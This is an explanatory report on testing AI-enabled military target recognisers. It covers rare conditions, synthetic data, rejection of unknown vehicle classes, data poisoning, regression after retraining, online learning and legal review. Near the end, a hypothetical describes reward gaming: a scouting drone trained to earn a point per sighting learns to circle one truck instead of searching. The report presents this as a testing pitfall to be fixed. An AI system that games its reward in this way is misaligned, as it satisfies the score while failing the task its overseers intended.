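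### Deciding when coverage suffices

Testers can compare the combinations of settings in the expected domain with those in the training data. If the domain contains 200 pairs of settings, such as "snow" with "low sun", and 30 never occur in the training images, 15 percent of the pairs are new to the recogniser. The Department of Defense lists measures of this type, along with *surprise adequacy*, which estimates how unusual an input is for a particular network. Testers can use both to find gaps, but cannot tell from either whether the recogniser will fail there.

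The department concedes that it generally lacks measures for comparing data with the expected operating environment, so experts will have to judge the match until later tests provide results. It also advises that test points may have to be closer together and cover a wider range than in standard statistical designs. According to a National Academies study for the Air Force, users help determine how much testing is enough, and they will compare the system's performance with its performance before it had AI. For a recogniser used in snow, that means measuring how well crews perform in snow without it.

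### When a good average hides a rare failure

A representative test can still lead an army to choose the wrong model. Suppose 10,000 test images show vehicles of known classes, and 50 of them show ambulances whose red crosses are covered in snow. Two recognisers make the following errors, and in the rare condition every error consists of calling an ambulance a tank:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
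| Errors in 9,950 ordinary images | 199 | 249 |
| Errors in 50 images of snow-covered ambulances | 30 | 0 |
| Overall error rate | 2.29% | 2.49% |

Model A meets a requirement of at most 2.4 percent error and model B does not, even though A mistakes 60 percent of these ambulances for tanks. B makes 50 more ordinary errors than A but mistakes 30 fewer ambulances for tanks. B is the better choice if one such mistake counts for more than 50/30, or about 1.7, ordinary errors.

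Training can create the same problem. Correcting all 30 mistakes lowers the average error by at most 0.3 percentage points, so an algorithm that minimises average error may leave them uncorrected in exchange for small improvements elsewhere. The Department of Defense notes that developers can instead train for better worst-case performance and accept a worse average.

The department wants data to cover the whole mission and to be statistically representative of it. These aims conflict when a condition is rare. If snow-covered ambulances appear in only 0.5 percent of images, a representative set would need about 59,800 images to include 299 of them, the number of failure-free trials needed to support a claimed error rate below 1 percent. Collecting 299 such images deliberately would take far less work.

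A test plan can include both a representative set and a deliberately collected one for the rare condition, with a separate limit for each.

### Synthetic data for rare conditions

Developers may be unable to get even 299 suitable photographs, so they increasingly use *synthetic data*, which they make by altering or blending real images or by running a simulator. For example, a program can add snow to a thousand pictures of tanks in an afternoon.

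A recogniser may learn from details that nobody thought to reproduce correctly in its synthetic training images. In a real infrared image of a tank, the warm engine may have melted the snow above it, whereas a simple image-generating program spreads the snow evenly. A recogniser trained on the synthetic images could learn to rely on an even covering and miss the real tank. The Department of Defense explains that synthetic images carry over to real operations only if they share the relationships that the model uses, and that developers usually do not know in advance which relationships those will be.

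It recommends comparing real and synthetic data with *principal components analysis*, which finds the main ways a dataset varies. A clear difference suggests a fault in the synthetic images. A close match is less informative, because a recogniser can rely on a small detail that contributes little to the overall variation. Developers should also watch during training for a growing gap between results on real and synthetic images.

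Adding snow only to pictures of tanks can also do harm, because snow then becomes a misleading clue, as grass did in the earlier example. Developers also need snowy pictures without tanks.

Synthetic data are safer for training than for the final test. If the recogniser learns the wrong thing from artificial snow, a test on real snow can reveal it. But if the test images are artificial too, the same mistake in the program that generates the snow can affect both training and testing, allowing the recogniser to pass. A failure on synthetic images is still useful, because testers can use it to decide which real pictures to collect first. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended a similar approach for autonomous systems, with thousands of simulated cases followed by real trials to check that the simulation matches reality in extreme cases.

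## Objects of a class the system was never taught

A recogniser trained to name tanks can give the right answer for a tank in snow. But if its only classes are "tank", "truck" and "car", it has no right answer for a tractor. The tractor belongs to an *unknown class*, a kind of object that developers did not train the recogniser to name. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that traditional classifiers must put every input into one of their trained classes, so such a recogniser labels the tractor a tank, a truck or a car.

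### Why confidence may not reveal the error

A neural network usually gives each class a raw score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The sum covers only the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to 1 and no probability is left for "none of these". If the tractor scores 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car, the network reports a tank with 94 percent confidence. That figure measures how well "tank" fits compared with "truck" and "car", so it can be high even when "tank" fits poorly.

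Confidence can be highest for objects that are least like the training examples. Suppose a recogniser separates tanks from cars by length *L* in metres, and its confidence in "tank" is 1/(1 + exp(−2(*L* − 5.5))).

| Object | Length | Output | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 m | Car | 95% |
| Tank | 7 m | Tank | 95% |
| Tractor | 5 m | Car | 73% |
| Combine harvester | 10 m | Tank | 99.99% |

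A rule that ignores answers below 90 percent confidence would catch the tractor but not the harvester, because the harvester lies further from the dividing line than any real tank. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in real target recognisers, which can label unknown objects as known ones with high confidence because they were never trained on unknown ones.

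### Open-set recognition

Walter Scheirer and colleagues laid the foundations of *open-set recognition* in 2013. An open-set recogniser must classify objects of the known classes correctly and reject everything else. A *rejection* is an output indicating that the recogniser cannot assign an object to any known class. Scheirer's group also described *open-space risk*, the danger of giving a known label to regions far from any training example. The recogniser in the table runs this risk because it labels everything longer than 5.5 metres as a tank.

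Detecting unusual inputs is a different task from open-set recognition. A program that only flags outliers cannot tell a tank from a truck, as Safaei and colleagues point out. It may also flag a familiar vehicle that looks unusual, or miss an unfamiliar one that looks ordinary. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) used two sets of radar images. One showed two familiar vehicle classes from a much steeper angle than the training images, and the other contained 7,200 pictures of random noise. Both sets are unusual, but an open-set recogniser should name the vehicles and reject the noise.

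The class list determines what counts as unknown. An American Abrams tank is an unknown object if the listed class is "T-72", but a known object that looks different if the class is "tank". Testers have to settle this before they score anything.

### Methods of rejection

The simplest method is to report the recogniser's top class if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise reject the object. Some versions apply the threshold to the largest raw score instead, because softmax, which converts raw scores into confidences, keeps only the differences between them. An object with raw scores of 8 and 2 gets the same confidence as one with scores of 3 and −3, about 99.8 percent, but a threshold of 5 on the raw score would reject the second object.

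A second approach measures how far an object lies from the known classes in *feature space*, where a network represents each image by a list of numbers it has learned to compute. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) applies it to the radio signals of drones:

1. For each known class, a program computes the average feature list *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how the examples spread around that average.
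2. For a new signal with features *z*, it computes the *Mahalanobis distance* to each class, √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*z* − *μ*)). This is the distance from the average in units of the class's own spread.
3. It finds the nearest class and accepts the signal only if the distance is less than the mean distance within that class plus three standard deviations.
4. It collects rejected signals so that it can later group them into new classes.

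The three in step 3 is a choice, although the paper calls this rule "parameter-free". With two features that follow bell curves, the rule would reject about 0.6 percent of known objects. A larger number would reject fewer known objects but accept more unknown ones.

The distance is also only as reliable as the features used to compute it. If tracks are enough to separate tanks from trucks, the network may never learn a feature that separates tanks from bulldozers, which also have tracks. A bulldozer can then fall in the middle of the tanks in feature space.

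Developers can instead train with example outliers, such as pictures of tractors and cranes labelled "other", or with artificial ones. *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition in SAR Targets* (2025) generates outliers for radar images. Safaei and colleagues need no extra pictures because they train a yes-or-no classifier for each vehicle, using the other known vehicles as counterexamples. An "other" class helps most with objects that resemble its examples, so a recogniser whose only example outliers are tractors may not reject a crane.

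### Measuring rejection

Each of these methods produces a score for how familiar an object seems, and testers need two rates to judge a threshold on that score. The *acceptance rate* here is the share of known objects that score above the threshold, and the *false-acceptance rate* is the share of unknown objects that score above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often combine the results for every threshold into one number, the *area under the curve* (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counted as half. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

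A system with an AUC of 0.90 may still accept many unknown objects. If the scores of known and unknown objects follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of known objects also accepts about 43 percent of unknown ones. Real scores may be distributed differently, so a requirement should set limits on both acceptance rates at the threshold the weapon will use.

### Results on infrared and radar images

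*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (2025) tested a method that adds a second network to an existing classifier. The second network scores whether an object is known, and the method multiplies the classifier's probabilities by that score. The researchers used US Army infrared images of 11 military and civilian vehicles and left the unknown vehicles out of training.

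| Known vehicles | Unknown vehicles | AUC | Accuracy on known vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | T-72 tank, ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun, pickup, sport utility vehicle | 0.90 | 83% |
| Five tracked types | Six wheeled types | 0.79 | 79% |
| Six wheeled types | Five tracked types | 0.87 | 70% |

The choice of unknowns mattered even more for a competing method, which relies on the scores of a carefully trained classifier. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, when the wheeled vehicles were unknown, and 0.80 when the tracked vehicles were. Another competing method scored 0.45 with the tracked vehicles unknown, so it rated unknown vehicles as more familiar than known ones slightly more often than not.

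A different network design raised classification accuracy in the first test by one point but worsened rejection, lowering the AUC from 0.90 to 0.82. Earlier work cited in the SCOUR study had found that classification and rejection usually improve together. One comparison does not refute that, but it is a reason to measure rejection directly.

Safaei and colleagues used eight vehicle types from the same image collection. For each repetition of the experiment, they randomly chose five types as known and treated the other three as unknown. In thermal images, their method's AUC was 0.96 at one and two kilometres and 0.88 at three. A plain threshold on confidence did almost as well, with AUCs of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.86. The difference at three kilometres is much smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions, which was almost 0.09.

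The new method's advantage was clearer when the recogniser had to name the known vehicles as well as reject the others. On thermal images from all ranges, it was 86 percent accurate, compared with 78 percent for the plain threshold. The researchers cut each vehicle out of the picture using its recorded position, so these figures leave out any errors a weapon would make in finding the vehicle.

A confidence threshold worked well in one study, but a similar method performed close to chance in the other. The studies differ in their networks, image sizes and vehicle lists, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. But a contractor's AUC is measured on a particular set of unknown objects and may not hold for another.

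Radar images show a similar dependence. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trained recognisers on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle classes and tested them on the other three, as well as on less closely related images. More training examples per class greatly improved detection of the three held-out vehicles but hardly changed the results for the other unknowns. The paper also removed bulldozers and tanks from one set of unknowns because it was unclear whether they belonged there.

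### Look-alike test objects

In radar research, a *confuser* is an object that a recogniser might mistake for a target. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) included a confuser test on MSTAR images. A good confuser has to resemble a target to the sensor, but not necessarily to a person. A metal skip doesn't look like a tank, but its corners can produce strong radar echoes.

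*Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) describes a test with a simulated tree and a simulated country house. The researchers made 21 images of each, at steps of five degrees, and pasted them into real radar backgrounds to check that their detector responded to vehicles and not to traces of the pasting. The test suits that purpose, but it provides little evidence about unknown objects in general, because its 42 images show only two objects and neither is much like a tank.

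### Twenty rejected vehicle types

Testers can only photograph unknown objects that they have thought of. Suppose they hold out 20 vehicle types from training, take 100 pictures of each, and find that the recogniser rejects all 20 types. Let *p* be the share of all unknown types that it would wrongly accept. The formula for failure-free trials then gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

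*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The recogniser could therefore still accept about 14 percent of unknown types. The test has 2,000 pictures but only 20 trials, because it measures how the recogniser treats new types.

Even the 14 percent figure is valid only if the testers drew the 20 types at random from those the weapon will meet. Nobody has a complete list of those types, and testers are likely to use whatever vehicles the range owns or can borrow. A random draw from a country's vehicle register would support the calculation for registered vehicles, but not for home-made armoured cars or most other objects found in a war.

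The share of unknown types that a recogniser wrongly accepts can also differ from the share of individual unknown objects that it wrongly accepts in use. If it wrongly accepts only one unknown type out of 100, but that type is the tractor, it may be wrong about half the unknown objects in farming country.

Testers can find confusers that nobody thought of by running the recogniser on thousands of pictures of an area known to contain no tanks. Every output of "tank" is then an error, and the picture shows what caused it. The test needs no list of object types and hardly any labelling, but it covers only the places and times in the pictures, so a peacetime survey will include plenty of tractors but few burnt-out buses.

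### What learning theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in several settings, no algorithm can learn to detect unknown classes from examples of the known ones alone. To count as learning, the algorithm's error had to approach the lowest achievable as the training set grew, whatever unknown objects appeared later. They extended these results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

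The simplest obstacle is overlap. Suppose that at long range 10 percent of tanks and 10 percent of tractors produce the same grey smudge, and every other picture is clear. If the recogniser calls smudges tanks, it is right about all tanks and wrong about 10 percent of tractors. If it rejects smudges, the errors are the other way round. With a share *α* of tractors among the objects it meets, the two rules have these total errors:

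- Accept smudges: 0.1*α*
- Reject smudges: 0.1(1 − *α*)

Accepting is better when *α* is below one half, and rejecting is better when it is above. But the training pictures contain no tractors, so a million more such pictures would not show which rule to choose.

Fang and colleagues then assumed that no picture could come from both a known and an unknown class. Detection was still not learnable in general for ordinary neural networks unless the number of possible inputs was finite. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but it is too large for this exception to give a tester any practical assurance. The problem is that any finite training set leaves gaps, and a picture in a gap could show either a tank or something else.

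Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that the impossibility remains even with no restriction on the kind of rule the algorithm may learn. They also showed that detection can be learned if every known input is at least some distance *τ* from every unknown one. The algorithm can then accept anything closer than *τ* to a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unknown object, and it rejects fewer known ones as examples accumulate. Detection can also be learned if known and unknown inputs do not overlap and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly.

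These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not predict that a particular recogniser will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear gap. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style.

Random noise probably meets that condition, but a bulldozer may not, and an enemy who builds decoys is trying to close the gap. The helpful assumptions are about objects that testers have not seen, so testers who have checked the gap for 20 vehicles still have to assume it for a 21st.

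### The manual's independent test dataset

The US Department of Defense's manual requires the independent test set for an AI-enabled system to contain "out-of-distribution samples". The manual's glossary does not define the term, and the manual does not specify how many samples to include, how to choose them or what the pass mark is.

The set's stated purpose is to demonstrate robustness to "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". A programme could satisfy that wording with pictures of known tanks in snow, without including any unknown class. The samples may also be synthetic. The manual says the set should grow over time and suggests measuring how much it differs from the training data, but a set can differ greatly and still contain nothing that looks like a tank.

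A manual that covers many kinds of system cannot reasonably prescribe a number of tractors. It could require each programme to fill in the missing terms. For a tank recogniser, an invented version might read:

> The independent set shall include 60 types of vehicle and machine absent from all training data, drawn at random from a list approved by the test agency, with 100 images of each. The correct output for these images is "unknown". The recogniser shall not output "tank" for more than 2 images of any one type. At the same threshold, it shall correctly identify at least 90 percent of tanks.

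If all 60 types pass, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the types on the list would fail. The last sentence prevents a recogniser from passing by rejecting everything.

### What rejection costs

A stricter threshold rejects more unknown objects but also more real targets. The next table shows this trade-off for an area with 20 tanks and 200 farm machines of unknown types, continuing the bell-curve example with an AUC of 0.90.

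| Tanks accepted | Farm machines accepted |
|---|---|
| 19 (95%) | 88 (44%) |
| 16 (80%) | 34 (17%) |
| 10 (50%) | 7 (4%) |

If the army reduces false acceptances to 4 percent, the recogniser will miss half the tanks. When the recogniser accepts a farm machine, it may label the machine a tank, a truck or a car. Testers should report these outcomes separately, because mistaking a tractor for a tank is usually much worse than mistaking it for a truck.

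The army also has to decide what the weapon does after a rejection. A drone with enough fuel can circle and look again, or send the picture to an operator. In the first row of the table, the operator would receive 112 pictures of farm machines and one of a tank. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 19 minutes, and the tank may have moved by then. A missile seconds from impact may not have time to consult an operator, so its designers have to choose in advance whether it flies on, turns away or destroys itself.

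Holding fire is a sensible default for a weapon that searches for tanks, and the law has a separate rule for cases of doubt. It can be the wrong default for a ship's missile defence, where an unfamiliar object approaching at high speed may be a new enemy weapon. In both cases "unknown" means that the recogniser wasn't trained on that class of object, and the requirement has to specify what the system does next. Testers can then check this on a range by driving a tractor in front of the weapon and recording its response.

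## Training data and the validity of earlier tests

When a recogniser labels a tractor as a tank, developers can add pictures of tractors and retrain it. The new version may stop making this mistake, but testers can't assume that it still recognises everything the old one did. They have to find out what changed in the data and how much of the earlier test evidence still applies.

### From requirements to data

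In ordinary software, engineers can link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests that check that code. For the Patriot, they can trace a requirement to predict a missile's position to the range-gate program, and then to the routine that converted clock counts into seconds. A programmer who changes that routine can look up which tests to repeat.

A recogniser also contains code, but most of it is general-purpose. The same program can learn to find tanks or cats, depending on the pictures it is trained on. Its parameters hold what it has learned, and no single parameter corresponds to "detect tanks in snow". The Department of Defense explains in its testing manual that such systems derive their logic from patterns in the training data. Testers therefore have to check the data too.

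Engineers can still link requirements to data. An invented record for a tank recogniser might read:

| Requirement | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Detect tanks in snow | 4,000, from two winters in Norway | 400, from a winter in Finland |
| Detect tanks under nets | 150, all with the same type of net | None |
| Do not report ambulances as tanks | 900, none in snow | 300, including 50 in snow |

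This record shows that nobody has tested the recogniser on tanks under nets. It does not show that 4,000 snowy images were enough, or that the recogniser learned the shape of a tank from them. A link to code is stronger because a programmer can read the routine and work out what it will do.

### Verifying and validating a dataset

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether the data are correct and usable for training, from *validation*, which checks whether they suit the mission. A set of 50,000 correctly labelled examples of tanks in the desert could pass verification but fail validation for a war in Norway.

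| | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Do the records show where each image came from and whether anyone altered it? | Do the sensors and places resemble those of the mission? |
| Labels | Does each label match the object? | Do the labels include every class that matters to the mission? |
| Coverage | Are there enough images to train the model? | Do they cover the whole mission in realistic proportions? |

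A third step, *accreditation*, is official approval of the data for a particular use. Department policy requires all three steps for data used to develop AI models, but when the guidebook appeared in February 2025, there was no official guidance on how to comply.

Testers can start with a *data card*, a short document that gives the source of the data, the date and purpose of collection, any changes developers made, and any known limitations. The changes matter because cleaning can remove useful images. For example, a program that discards unusually dark images as faulty may also discard most of those taken at night.

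The origin of test images also determines whether they are independent of the training images. The department's manual bans sharing images between the two sets, but consecutive frames from one flight could meet that rule and still show almost the same scene. Testers therefore need to know which flight each image came from and keep all images from the test flights out of training.

They also have to look for *data poisoning*, in which an enemy plants misleading examples. If 200 of 100,000 training images are poisoned, a random check of 300 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one, and the checker may not notice anything wrong with it. Records of who supplied the images and who could alter them are therefore at least as important as spot checks.

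A training set can be correctly labelled and still contain a misleading mixture of images. The guidebook describes "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many giraffes and too few pictures without them. A training set made by photographing tanks on a range could similarly lead a model to report tanks where there are none.

### Access to a contractor's data

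Testers can check these things only if they can see the data, which often belong to a contractor. The manual requires programme managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. It also lists what testers should seek through the contract, including the trained parameters, the training settings and access to the contractor's computing environment.

These instructions bind the department's own staff, so the contractor's duties depend on the contract. The Department of Defense warns that standard clauses on "data" may not cover training data, and that those on "software" may not cover the model. The usual federal procurement rules also rest on the presumption that the government will generally not want to pay for data. Officials therefore have to negotiate access early. However, the guidebook also advises against fixing evaluation criteria too soon,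 because developers may need to try several approaches.

A contractor may have good commercial reasons to keep its data private. Testers could check the data without owning them, by comparing their test images with the training set on the contractor's premises. Without access, they can still measure a detection rate on new images, but they cannot rule out overlap with the training set or tell which conditions it left out. In some programmes the government cannot even run the model separately from the rest of the system. In those cases the department recommends tests aimed at typical failures of learned models, such as sensitivity to small changes in the input.

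### New failures after retraining

Suppose version A of a recogniser is wrong on 5 percent of 10,000 test images and version B on 4 percent. B makes 100 fewer errors, but it may not make the same ones. A *new failure* is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Researchers also call it a negative flip. Let *a* and *b* be the error rates of the two versions, *f* the share of all images that B fixes, and *n* the share that are new failures. Then

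*b* = *a* − *f* + *n*

The error rates determine only the difference between fixes and new failures.

| Overlap between the errors | Images fixed | New failures |
|---|---|---|
| All of B's errors are also A's | 100 | 0 |
| The errors are independent | 480 | 380 |
| No error is shared | 500 | 400 |

In the last row, B fails on 4 percent of all images, and A gets all of those right. An army that compared only the two error rates would see the same improvement in all three rows.

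D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of equally accurate image classifiers disagreed on an average of 16 percent of images, which gives some idea of how many new failures retraining could cause. Because the classifiers were equally accurate, replacing one with another would fix as many errors as it introduced, so it could cause new failures on at most about 8 percent of images. The true figure is lower if some disagreements were between two wrong answers. These classifiers differed only in their random seed, whereas retraining usually changes the data too.

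For the same net gain, new failures also weaken the evidence that B is better. If A makes 50 errors and B makes 40 in a smaller test of 1,000 images, B could have ten fixes and no new failures, or 48 fixes and 38 new failures. If the versions were equally good, each changed result would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure. Ten changed results would then all be fixes in about one in 1,000 tests, whereas 86 changed results would give B a net gain of at least ten in about 17 percent of tests.

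### How retraining differs from a patch

*Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini, 2025), a review of 124 papers, repeats a common rule of thumb that in learned systems "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A recogniser with a single parameter shows how this can happen. It reports a tank when an object's length in the image is above a threshold, and training picks the threshold that gives the fewest errors. The first training set contains 100 tanks that measure 7 metres and 20 trucks that measure 6 metres, all in the desert. A threshold of 6.5 metres classifies all 120 correctly.

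Developers then add images of 50 tanks in snow to the training data. The snow hides the tanks' ends, so they appear only 5.8 metres long, and the old threshold misses all 50. A threshold of 5.5 metres detects them but misclassifies the 20 desert trucks as tanks. Training sets the lower threshold because it produces 20 errors instead of 50. All 20 are new failures, and none is in the snowy images that the developers added.

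A real network has millions of parameters and may learn to treat snow separately, but testers cannot tell from the added images whether it has.

Every software update needs retesting, but the retesting is harder to limit after retraining than after a patch to ordinary code. A patch can also cause faults in unexpected places, for instance when two routines share memory. However, a programmer can usually trace which routines use the changed one and, if the others are properly isolated, show that the patch cannot affect them. Testers cannot rule out effects in this way after retraining, because most outputs of a typical neural network depend on most of its parameters. A local change to the training data can therefore alter behaviour anywhere, and there may be no small set of affected functions to retest.

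Developers also cannot fix a single new failure the way a programmer fixes a line of code, and retraining the model to remove it may cause other failures.

Developers can restore some isolation by leaving the desert model unchanged, training a second model for snow, and writing a rule that switches between them. Results in the desert stay the same as long as the switch selects the desert model there, so testers can concentrate on the snow model and the switch. But the weapon needs room for two models, and the switch has to detect snow reliably.

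### Regression tests and acceptance rules

A *regression test* repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether something that worked has stopped working. The Department of Defense requires test plans to state when and how often developers train a model, and what regression testing follows. Its manual also calls for records of each version of the data and model, and for a way to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems, but it sets no limit on new failures.

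To count them, testers have to run both versions on the same images and keep the result for each image, since an overall score does not show which cases changed. An invented acceptance rule might read:

> On the independent test set, the new version shall make no more errors than the old one, and new failures shall not exceed 1 percent of images. On a further 299 images of ambulances that the old version classified correctly, the new version shall make no errors.

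If the 299 ambulance images are a random sample, passing the test supports the claim that the new version fails on fewer than 1 percent of the ambulances that the old one got right. Banning all new failures would be impractical, because even a version with a new-failure rate of 0.1 percent would have about ten new failures in 10,000 images. Developers can reduce new failures by giving extra weight during training to cases that the old version got right, though this may limit improvement elsewhere.

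Repeated attempts can also let an inadequate model pass by luck, because the manual allows training and its checks to be repeated until the model meets the required figures. Suppose the limit is a 4 percent error rate and each new version's true error rate is 5 percent. A version tested on 1,000 fresh images has about an 8 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one version passes in ten independent attempts is about 57 percent. Testing the passing version again on fresh images would catch most such cases.

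Reusing the same test images is also risky, because developers can learn from which versions pass even if they never see the images. For this reason, and because conditions change, testers should add new images to the independent set over time. They should also keep some old ones so that they can still count new failures.

### Compression and other changes

A model can change without retraining. The computer in a missile has limited power, memory and cooling, so engineers may compress a model that ran on a large computer during development. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 reduces a network with 100 million parameters from 400 megabytes to 100 megabytes.

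Eight bits can represent 256 values. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, the values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding shifts each parameter by up to 0.004. The shifts partly cancel when the network adds many terms together. In a sum of 1,000 parameters, each multiplied by an input of 1, the total shift has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If "tank" leads "truck" by 3 points, the answer will almost certainly stay the same, but a lead of 0.05 can easily disappear. Close results are probably most common for distant or half-hidden vehicles, so compression may do more harm in difficult conditions than the overall accuracy suggests.

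Some of the decisions that change after compression may be fixes, so testers have to count new failures, as they do after retraining. Unlike a retrained model, a compressed model is meant to reproduce the original, so testers can run both on 100,000 unlabelled images and have analysts examine only those where the answers differ. This finds the errors that compression introduced, but not those carried over from the original model.

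Earlier tests can also lose their value while the model file stays the same, for instance when an army fits a new camera or the enemy changes its camouflage. The manual requires programmes to decide in advance what will trigger new operational testing. These triggers work only if someone watches for such changes, and three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would.

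### Systems that learn in use

Some systems could keep learning after an army deploys them, which engineers call *online learning*. The weapon adjusts its parameters in response to what it encounters, so testers have no fixed version to approve. Online learning is attractive because the enemy adapts too. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, compares this with spam filters, which have to keep up with new tricks. Freezing the model makes it easier to test but stops it from adapting.

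Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to the protocol to carry out a *legal review* when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether it could be used lawfully. Some lawyers fear that online learning could invalidate this review as soon as the weapon is in use.

Kwik considers this fear often overstated, because changing individual parameters does not fundamentally change a model's behaviour. That is plausible for one small update to a trained network, but small updates can add up. If a system changes its answer on 0.1 percent of cases each day, it could differ from the reviewed version on as many as 10 percent after 100 days. There may be no single day when a new review is obviously needed.

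US policy requires a new review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, mission, environment or targets come to "substantially differ" from what officials approved. For a weapon that keeps learning in service, an army could define "substantially" with a numerical limit. Each night, the weapon's software might process 10,000 stored images and compare its answers with those of the reviewed version. If more than 50 answers differed, or any image's label had changed from "ambulance" to "tank", the weapon would go back to the reviewed version until people had examined the changes. The designers would also need to restrict how much the weapon could learn in a day, so that it stayed within the limit between checks.

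Kwik proposes treating every approval as provisional and continuing to review the system with data from its use, as regulators do with some commercial products. He argues that even a frozen model needs this. In his hypothetical example, a pattern on local clothing causes drones to mistake civilians for targets, but only from a certain angle. The fault was there from the start, so a rule that requires a new review only after a change would not apply. Commanders in separate units might each dismiss one incident as an accident, but their combined reports would show that the error recurs.

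Kwik concedes that current law probably does not require such continuing reviews, that they would burden states that have few resources, and that they might take longer than the one-month operation in his example. He therefore also wants commanders to monitor harm to civilians and restrict a system's use before a formal review is complete. Such monitoring depends on armies collecting the right information, and he cites criticism that post-attack assessments focus on whether the target was destroyed.

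Automated tests could probably detect lost abilities quickly enough to keep up with a learning weapon, since a computer can replay thousands of stored images overnight. It is much harder to show that what the weapon has newly learned is correct, because that requires labelled images of the new conditions, and in a war analysts may need days to identify an object. If 100 vehicles each learn separately, testers also have 100 models to check.

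For functions that select targets, it is safer to collect data in the field, retrain at a base and release a new version after regression testing. This is somewhat slower, which can be a disadvantage against an enemy that changes its methods every few days. US policy adds to the pressure for speed by requiring proof, before an autonomous weapon is fielded, that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A quick correction still needs a regression test, so an army has to prepare the images, labels and acceptance limits in advance.

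## Testing learned manoeuvre and mission planning

A drone that has found a tank must then choose how to approach it. Testers can check a range log to see whether the object is a tank, but no log lists the right approach. The drone might fly in low from the north, or circle south and attack with the sun behind it. Either could work, and the better choice depends partly on what the tank's crew does next.

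### One verdict for 15,000 decisions

In 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which software pilots flew simulated F-16s against each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second. It moved the controls 50 times a second, so a fight that lasted the full 300 seconds contained 15,000 decisions. Testers can easily see who won, but the result doesn't show which of those decisions were good. A pilot can win after a poor turn because the opponent made a worse one. To judge the turn, testers would have to know how the fight would have gone after each alternative.

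Old recordings are also of little use for testing manoeuvre functions. Testers can run a new recogniser on last year's images because its answers do not change what the camera saw. But if a new manoeuvre function turns left where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Testers then need a live flight or a simulator, and any errors in the simulator carry over into the test.

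The result also depends on the opponent. In sets of 100 fights, one of the Lockheed team's programs averaged 28 wins against aggressive opponents and 22 against defensive ones. Another averaged 19 and 22. A required win rate therefore means little without a list of opponents and starting positions.

The same program can win or lose a dogfight from the same starting conditions. The team found that identical networks gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. A rounding error in an image recogniser affects only that image, but in a dogfight each error slightly changes the position from which the next decision is made. Over thousands of decisions, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team therefore limited the network's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two.

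### Reward functions in place of requirements

Lockheed's program learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to raise its score. Developers write the formula for the score, called the *reward function*, as a numerical stand-in for a written requirement such as "win dogfights without hitting the ground".

Training roughly maximises the expected value of

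*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *rₜ* is the reward *t* steps from now and *γ* is a discount factor slightly below 1. The Lockheed team set *γ* to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent of its value, and one ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. For the parts of the program that moved the controls, a requirement about winning a five-minute fight had become a formula about the next few seconds. A separate part, which chose between them ten times a second, looked further ahead.

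A system can score well on such a formula without doing what the formula was meant to reward. Suppose an army wants a scouting drone to find as many vehicles as possible, and gives it one point each time a vehicle enters the camera's view. In ten minutes, a drone that searches the whole area finds six vehicles and scores 6, while one that flies back and forth over a single truck, so that the truck enters the view every 20 seconds, scores 30, so training favours the second behaviour. Giving a point only for the first sighting of each vehicle would fix this, provided that the software can recognise a vehicle it has already seen.

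Developers often add such gaps when they try to make learning easier. A reward that arrives only at the end of a fight gives untrained software almost nothing to learn from, so they use *reward shaping*, which adds points for behaviour that experts consider good. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account of the contest, warns that this often encourages behaviour "not in the spirit of the game". The organisers preferred to train their own software pilots on a series of easier tasks that gradually became the real one.

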